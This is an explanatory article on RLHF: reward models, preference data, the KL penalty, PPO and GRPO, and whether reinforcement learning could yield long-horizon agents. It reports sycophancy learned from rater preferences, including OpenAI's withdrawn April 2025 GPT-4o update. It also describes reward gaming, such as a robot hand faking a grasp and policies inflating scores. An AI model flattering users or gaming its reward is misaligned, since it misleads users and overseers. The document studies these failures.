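# Reinforcement learning from human feedback on base language models, and whether it could produce long-horizon agents

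## Base models, reinforcement learning and the question of long-horizon agents

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers build one in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and carries out tasks.

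Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known post-training method. Human raters compare answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that this second network scores highly. The method became famous with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. Developers have since applied the same method to jobs with many steps, such as repairing a fault in a software project or answering a question through a long series of web searches. A system that repeatedly acts, receives the result and acts again is called an agent. It remains an open question whether reinforcement learning on top of a base model yields agents that pursue goals over long periods and draw on broad knowledge of the world.

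### Tokens and the next-token objective

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each point in a text the network assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. Pre-training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to maximise the log probability of the tokens that really came next:

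$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ are the tokens of the text and $\theta$ are the weights. If the network gives the true next token a probability of one half, that position adds about −0.69 to the sum; a probability of one in a hundred adds −4.6. Confident mistakes therefore lower the sum a great deal. Each training step shifts the weights slightly to make the observed text more probable. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

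To predict web text well, a network must continue contracts, arguments, recipes and source code each in their own style. John Schulman, who led post-training at OpenAI in 2024, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that a base model can take on many different personas and produce text that looks like random pages from the internet. Post-training then aims for a much narrower range of behaviour, that of a helpful assistant.

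Schulman also said that the objective makes base models very calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among the predictions to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out right. The calibration comes from the logarithm in the objective. Suppose the training text follows a certain phrase with "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" the rest, and the model gives "rain" a probability of $q$ and "snow" a probability of $1-q$. Its average score is then $0.7 \log q + 0.3 \log(1-q)$, which is −0.69 at $q = 0.5$, −0.61 at $q = 0.7$ and −0.76 at $q = 0.9$. The score is highest when $q$ equals the true frequency, so overstating or understating the probability lowers it. Statisticians call such a score proper.

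That argument covers single tokens, but it less obviously covers the meaning of a whole answer, which a model can phrase in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this and found nearly all of its base models well calibrated about meanings too, including small ones with under a billion weights. But when base models wrote out their reasoning before answering a mathematics question, their confidence no longer matched their accuracy.

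A base model is awkward to use. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in gambling law and a remark about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the correct name but differed in what they wrote around it. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may well respond with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

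### Policy, reward, episode and return

Reinforcement learning is a way of training by trial and error. Lambert's smallest example is a thermostat that starts with no idea of its job and has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. The temperature at any moment is the state, and turning the heater on or off is the action. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. An episode is one complete run, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that run:

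$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, unless $\gamma = 1$, when all rewards count equally.

At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random. Suppose that in one episode the heater happens to be on mostly while the room is cold, for a return of 7, and that in another it is on mostly while the room is warm, for a return of 2. The training step makes the actions of the better episode more probable in the states where they occurred, and those of the worse episode less probable. A good episode can contain bad actions, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but over many episodes these accidents average out and the policy learns to heat a cold room without being told which action was right. Reward can only strengthen what the policy sometimes does, so if the heater never came on, rewarding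 a warm room would not teach the policy to turn it on.

In this scheme, the language model is the policy. Pre-training raises the log probability of tokens that people wrote, while reinforcement learning raises or lowers the log probability of tokens that the model has just generated, by an amount that depends on the score. Reinforcement learning therefore needs someone or something to recognise a good answer, but nobody has to write one.

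Lambert lists several ways in which RLHF differs from the textbook setting. Training starts from a pretrained network with many abilities, whereas the thermostat started from random behaviour. The action is a whole reply, which receives a single reward, usually with no discounting. Each episode consists of one prompt and one reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same process token by token, with each new state consisting of the text so far plus the latest token. In both descriptions, nothing outside the model responds before the episode ends. A coding agent, by contrast, runs a test, receives an error message and has to continue from there.

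### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. It keeps the next-token objective but applies it to prompts paired with good responses, and it counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to answer rather than to imitate users. Next comes preference training, which uses raters' comparisons to determine which responses are better. In the classic version, a reward model turns those comparisons into a score, and reinforcement learning raises the score while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. The most recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running a unit test on code. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide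 to Agentic AI*, the reinforcement learning step itself stays the same when a checker replaces the reward model.

In the practical manual *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) summarizes the division of labour: supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste by scoring outputs with a learned judge, and verifiable rewards teach judgment by scoring outputs with a program.

Strictly speaking, RLHF is only one part of this sequence, reinforcement learning against a learned model of what raters prefer. When ChatGPT appeared, RLHF was the central piece of post-training, and for a while people used the name for all of post-training. Three recipes show how much has been added around it. The figures for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, and for Tülu 3 come from Lambert. The figures for Rufus-Air, an openly documented model, come from *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues,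 2026).

| Recipe | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Verifiable rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | about 10,000 examples | reward model from 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 | none |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | about 1 million examples | about 1 million pairs of responses | about 10,000 prompts |
| Rufus-Air (Amazon, 2026) | 9 million examples | one stage, the last of eight | separate stages for reasoning and coding; program checks also in some stages for tool use |

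The order of these stages varies. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last and kept it short because a policy under training tends to find ways of raising its score without doing better work, which is easier under a judge of open-ended writing than under a unit test. Even so, the stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, which compares a model's replies with those of another model, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model of 2025 that popularised verifiable rewards, was trained in a different order. Its developers began with a small set of worked reasoning examples, ran a long stretch of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, returned to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a mixture of verifiable and preference rewards. Some newer recipes train several specialists separately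 and then merge their skills into one model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that commercial developers rarely run the preference pipeline just once; they keep renewing the comparisons and the reward model.

Training with verifiable rewards quickly went from an extra to a main stage. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called it the "de facto new major stage" of 2025. Raschka writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025) that essentially every major developer followed DeepSeek-R1 with a reasoning model of its own. Reinforcement learning still took a modest share of compute at that point, though the share has since grown. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for R1 at 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pre-train its base model.

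A current general-purpose model has normally been through all the stages, though the evidence for the leading commercial models is indirect, because their makers do not publish their full training methods. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5 mentions data from human trainers and reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason before it answers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data for reinforcement learning among the model's training text. Some specialised systems are exceptions. *ZGCM-1* (2026), about an open model for mathematics and web search, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by mixed reinforcement learning, with no separate preference stage.

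### The question and its parts

Programs that learned Atari games from scratch by reinforcement learning alone had a goal in a plain sense, since they chose moves for their effect on the final score, but they had no information about anything outside the game. Base models contain information about almost every subject and do not steer towards any particular outcome. Reinforcement learning on a base model could combine this broad knowledge with the pursuit of a goal, which could be useful or dangerous.

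To be competent over long tasks, a base model trained with reinforcement learning would have to keep to its aim across many steps, notice when something has gone wrong and recover. In 2024 Schulman told Patel that most training data covered single steps, and that any kind of training on long projects would make models a lot better at them. Patel suggested that models could work coherently for about five minutes, and asked whether each increase, to an hour, a week or a month, would take ten times the computing power. Schulman answered that longer tasks would require more intelligence and be more expensive to train for, but he doubted that the increase would follow such a clean rule. He also suggested that the training might not have to last as long as the tasks, because people probably plan for next month and for ten years ahead with the same mental machinery, and language can describe either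 span. He expected models to have other gaps besides coherence, including in taste and the handling of ambiguity.

Training a model to complete long tasks may or may not also give it goals that outlast them. A system could work for a week on a set of accounts, complete them, and have no tendency to bring about anything further. A system with a lasting goal would act during one task for the sake of the state of the world after that task ends. Success at long tasks is expected in either case, so it cannot by itself show whether a system has such goals. Schulman was willing to say that models have drives and goals "in some meaningful way", but he thought ordinary RLHF very safe because the reward concerns only whether people approve of a piece of text. He thought long tasks with tools might encourage strange intermediate steps, and an assignment as loose as making money might encourage harmful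 ones, but he found it hard to see why a well-specified coding job would. This was an experienced practitioner's intuition, from a time when, as he said, it was hard to get models to do anything coherent.

The knowledge from pre-training also has to survive post-training in a form the agent can use, though whether a base model knows the world in the sense an agent needs is disputed. Some damage to calibration is well documented. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) both cite earlier studies in which post-training made models' confidence less accurate, and the latter adds that this happens even when their answers become more accurate. It is less clear which stage causes the damage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three models of one lineage and found that the base model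 and its supervised version were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, whereas some of the earlier studies attribute the damage to instruction tuning. A model that misstates its confidence may still hold the information, and an agent could perhaps act on it.

Strictly speaking, the term RLHF does not cover training in which a program supplies the reward, because no rater's preference enters the score. The term is also now used more loosely. Chang and colleagues call their final stage RLHF, though they commissioned no new human annotation for any part of the recipe. The distinction matters because findings about one kind of reward may not carry over to another. For example, a flattering reply can raise a reward model's score but cannot make a failing unit test pass.

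## The reward model: how raters' comparisons become a score

Developers need a reward model when no program can check the result, as with a letter of condolence or an explanation of inflation. People can usually recognise a good letter or explanation, and a reward model turns that ability into a score that developers can use as often as training requires.

### Why raters compare

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define in code. Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper began by moving at random. From time to time a person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one closer to a backflip. A neural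 network learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained Hopper to get high scores from the network. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

The robot practised in the background for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), so the network supplied reward for far more behaviour than the person watched. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip than the one trained from the person's comparisons.

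The researchers judged the backflips themselves, so that experiment provides little evidence about outside raters. But for most of the standard robot tasks, the raters were contractors who had read only a one- or two-sentence description. Training on 700 of their comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and the method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on several of them.

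Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people found them much easier to give consistently than absolute scores. A rater who gives a clip seven out of ten in the morning may give it six in the afternoon, and another rater's seven may mean something else. Choosing the better of two clips requires no scale. The researchers also tested comparisons without human inconsistency, by having a computer supply either perfect scores or perfect comparisons. Comparisons still worked much better for the robots, whose rewards varied widely in size, but neither method was consistently better for Atari. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) found a similar advantage in models that judge robots. Its own model's judgments correlated with human ratings at 0.55 when it compared two attempts and at 0.42 when it scored one at a time.

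The researchers also had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them only at the start, the reward model sometimes learned just part of what the raters wanted. A program trained on it to play Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

### The Bradley-Terry model

With language models, the rater sees a prompt and two or more replies. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ranked four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. To make the reward model, OpenAI took a language model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead.

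A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the raters' choices. If reply A has the score $r_A$ and reply B has the score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that raters will choose A is 50%. It rises to 75% when A's score is 1.1 higher, and to 90% when it is 2.2 higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one player will beat the other.

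Training adjusts the network's weights to make the following loss small, on average, over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the network gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.9. If the rater chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.75$, or about 0.29, and the training step pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose B, the loss is $-\log 0.25$, or about 1.39, and the step pulls the scores together three times as strongly. When three raters in four choose A, these changes cancel out and the difference settles at about 1.1, the logarithm of three-to-one odds. Like the next-token objective, the loss is a proper score, so the network minimizes it on average by predicting how often raters choose each reply.

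A large difference in score therefore means that raters reliably choose one reply, which may be only slightly better. Two proofs will score far apart if every rater notices a typing error in one of them, but they may score the same if one has a fatal flaw that no rater notices.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 1.1 and the loss at 0.29. Since raters compare replies to the same prompt, the network could add a different constant for every prompt without changing the loss. A score of zero has no meaning of its own, and if a poem scores 2 and an answer about tax scores 5, the comparisons are no evidence that the tax answer is better. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that replies written by its labelers averaged zero. The scale does affect the predictions. Doubling both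 scores would raise the predicted 75% to 90%.

Giving each reply a single number also limits what the reward model can represent. A group of raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three numbers can reproduce that cycle. A network that judges every pair separately can, but *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that it learns less from the same amount of rating, because a single score combines information from all the comparisons involving a reply. In the paper's worked example with $K$ replies, the pairwise network's upper bound on error is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$. A single score also hides the reason for an even split. Raters may be indifferent, or two camps may hold strong and opposite views, and the two replies get equal scores in both cases. Some newer reward models, such as those in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026),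 represent disagreement by predicting a spread as well as an average.

### What the score estimates

The score estimates how favorably raters would judge a reply, compared with other replies to the same prompt, based on what they could see when rating it. "Raters" here means people like those who supplied the data, working under the same instructions.

Suppose a self-employed person asks whether she can deduct the cost of her home office from her taxes, and the model gives a clear and confident yes. A rater reads the reply for a minute or two and prefers it to a more hesitant one. Whether the reply is true depends on tax law, which the rater may not know. Whether it benefits the user may become clear only a year later, when she gets a refund or a penalty. If she acts on it, it may also affect other people, such as a business partner who copies her tax return. All of this enters the data only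 through the rater's guess. Careful raters often guess well, so approval correlates with truth and benefit to some extent. But if the rater is wrong, the reward model learns the wrong preference just as it would learn a right one.

The simplest example of the gap comes from the early robot work. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) points out a related problem with testing. If the same pool of people supplies the training data and evaluates the result, a good evaluation shows that the model has fitted their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what anyone cares about.

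InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. They judged replies to prompts that other people had written, so they had to guess what the user wanted. OpenAI also shaped their judgments by asking them to put helpfulness to the user first when rating replies for the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

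Raters' approval carries some information about truth, though it is an imperfect guide. Anthropic's researchers wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that they had not focused on honesty, because they expected techniques other than pure human feedback to work better for it. Their models still improved on tests of honesty, and most versions of InstructGPT were slightly more truthful than GPT-3, their base model.

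### Disagreement, length and flattery

Raters often disagree. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on summaries, the figure was 72%, compared with the 50% that random choices would give. It ranged from about 65% to about 85% depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the comparison. Combining the votes of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%, so careless mistakes probably explain just part of the disagreement. Agreement also depends on what raters are judging. The student annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed 70% of the time about helpfulness and 86% about harmlessness.

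Random disagreement among raters makes a reward model less precise, but it doesn't favour any particular kind of reply. Shared tastes do more harm, because the reward model learns to score them as quality. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the trained models ended up writing summaries of the maximum length allowed. In an earlier attempt, described in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labelers preferred summaries with sentences copied wholesale from the original, and the models learned to copy. The researchers had asked the labelers only to ensure accuracy, and copied sentences are accurate.

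Researchers have paid the most attention to agreement with the user. They call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user's wrong or unwise view. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) measured how well 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, predicted raters' choices in 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data. A language model labeled the pairs for these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

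The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false reply as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

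This kind of bias passes directly into the score. If 60% of raters choose an agreeing reply over an equally well-written correction, the Bradley-Terry model gives the agreeing reply an advantage of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this for averages over many replies. They also measured the advantage in publicly available reward models. For each question in which a user expressed a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

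It is less clear how much raters in general are to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object that earlier work often counted all agreement as sycophantic, although a model should agree with a user who is right. They used a language model to grade how strongly replies agreed with the user in three large datasets of human preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters chose the reply that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

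| Comparisons | Anthropic's preference data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in Anthropic's data favoured agreement most where the user was right, and agreement is appropriate there. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models, show a strong preference for agreement on moral and personal questions where the user was wrong. Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study differences in values, shows a slight preference against agreement. The bias seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even data full of appropriate agreement could be a problem if a reward model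 learns from it that agreement is good in general.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a public product involved GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

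OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. This assessment did not isolate the thumbs data as the cause.

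Users pressed those buttons themselves, so this signal did not depend on a contractor guessing what somebody else wanted. But it still recorded whether they liked the reply when they read it, and someone who has just been told that an impulsive plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up. OpenAI's trial with a small number of users had the same weakness, because it mostly measured whether they liked the model, and they did. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the positive results. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That would make the signal better reflect whether users benefit later, though satisfied users can still be mistaken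 about whether a reply helped them.

### How accurate reward models are

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. These results are better than they look, because raters disagree with one another, which limits how often even a perfect predictor could match an individual rater. If raters agree with one another 73% of the time, that limit is about 73% when they are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and about 84% when the disagreement is spread evenly over all comparisons.

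More recent tests often use replies whose quality researchers have checked, so they measure something closer to correctness than approval. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models, mostly on picking the one good reply out of four, where guessing would give 25%. The best, a small model with about 8 billion weights that produced a score directly, averaged 84.1%. The paper also tested general-purpose models given written instructions to judge the replies.

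| Model | Average | Factual accuracy | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (trained scorer) | 84.1% | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (instructed judge) | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 (instructed judge) | 76.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% |

The instructed judges are models from 2025, and later models may well do better. Even the best scorer picked the wrong reply about a third of the time when the prompt included an exact instruction that a simple program could have checked, such as avoiding a certain letter.

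A good result on such a test is only a rough guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with success at choosing the best of 16 finished replies. But in 17 reinforcement learning runs, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good results, and some high scorers did badly because they were built on a different language model from the one being trained. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between judges' accuracy on one standard test and the quality of the models they helped train, compared with 0.95 for a measure that also took the judges' stated reasons into account. For reward models that adapt to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 or 0.48 at best, depending on the formula. A fixed set of test replies cannot reproduce how the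 policy's replies change in response to the score during training.

### Judges that follow written principles

Many developers now replace some or all of the raters with a language model. In the simplest arrangement, the judging model receives a prompt, two replies and a written principle, for example that the reply should not help anyone cause injury. It picks the reply that better follows the principle, and a reward model learns from these choices as it would from a person's. Anthropic calls its version constitutional AI. The reward model for Claude 2 learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The Rufus-Air recipe used no new human ratings.

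A more detailed method is to give the judge a rubric, which lists criteria for a good reply, and have it decide how well the reply meets each one. For the question about the home office, a rubric might give three points for stating the correct rule, two for asking whether the user is employed or self-employed, and one for saying which records to keep. The total can serve directly as the reward, without comparisons or a separate reward model. This brings back absolute scores, but makes them easier to apply consistently because each criterion is a narrow question.

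Such judges keep much of the original idea, since they can assess open-ended writing that no program could check, and nobody has to write the ideal reply. They cost less than people, and anyone can read the criteria and object to them. But the backflip experiment worked because people could recognise something they found hard to put into words. A rubric requires somebody to put it into words, and anything the author leaves out earns no reward unless the judge supplies it. Like a human rater, the judge also has only the text at the time of rating, so it has no access to what later happens to the user.

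These judges match people more closely on some cases than on others. *RMB* compared several AI judging methods with human choices and found 76% to 98% agreement, but it used only cases on which all three annotators had agreed, which were presumably the easier ones.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that explicit rules or oversight by models could avoid passing on the biases of human raters. But the rules can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained a small language model once with rubrics that emphasised these values and once with rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. When they chose values at random instead,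 some made the model more sycophantic and others less.

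## Training against the reward model with a penalty for drift

A reward model learns from replies that one language model wrote, so its scores are most reliable for similar replies. During reinforcement learning, a policy trained only to raise the score could drift towards text unlike anything raters compared, where a high score means little. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually taken straight after supervised fine-tuning.

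### The objective

For each prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the replies $y$ that the policy writes. The second is the penalty, and the number $\beta$ sets its price. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model:

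$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives each of two replies a probability of 50%, and the policy moves to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. If $\beta$ is 1, the move is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than 0.37.

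The penalty is much larger for taking up replies the reference model almost never gives than for dropping replies it does give. Dropping one of the two replies altogether adds only 0.69 to the penalty, while always writing a reply that the reference model gives a one-in-a-million chance adds 13.8.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety. The need for variety would remain even if the reward model were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest average score writes the single best-scoring reply every time. Asked for a poem about autumn, it would always produce the same poem. Earlier experiments that maximised reward without a penalty produced less fluent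 and more repetitive text, in tasks from translation to storytelling.

### One training step

InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each step the policy wrote replies to a batch of 512 prompts, and the reward model scored every finished reply. The training program then calculated each reply's probability under the policy and the reference model.

Suppose one reply scores 1.5, and its log probability is −40 under the policy and −45 under the reference model. The difference, 5, is a single-sample estimate of the divergence. Such estimates are noisy and can be negative, but they average out to the true value. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty is 0.1 and the reward falls to 1.4. In practice, the program subtracts the penalty token by token but adds the reward model's score only at the last token.

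Whether a reward of 1.4 is good depends on the prompt. If the policy usually gets 1.8 on this prompt, the reply was worse than usual and should become less likely. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value network, to predict from the text so far how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than the value network predicted just before that token. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

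PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. InstructGPT set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, this expression rises until the probability reaches 12% and is flat from there on, so the sample gives no reason to go further. With a negative advantage, the push stops at 8%. The limit is there because the advantages describe replies from a slightly older policy, and become a worse guide the more the policy changes.

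Clipping restrains each step of training, but hundreds of small steps can still move the policy far. The KL penalty discourages this drift because it grows with the policy's total distance from a fixed starting point.

The value network is expensive, since it is often about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token when the score comes only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value network. The policy writes a whole group of replies to the same prompt, and the advantage of reply $i$ is

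$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Suppose the policy tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

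GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. The original version also keeps the KL penalty, but subtracts it directly in the objective instead of from the rewards. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, with a $\beta$ of 0.04, and raised a small model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. As Lambert explains, GRPO saves memory because it uses two large networks, while PPO needs a third for the value function, but GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt. Its credit assignment is also coarse, because every token in a reply gets the same advantage. If a solution contains a mistake but ends correctly, training makes the mistake more likely along with everything else in the solution.

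### The policy that training aims for

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple formula. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and reversing its sign turns the problem into minimising

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}$$

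The expression under the last fraction line is almost a set of probabilities, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum over all replies, and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

We now minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The optimal probability of each reply is therefore its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies add up to 1.

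Take a prompt with only three possible answers:

| | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Answer B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Answer C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

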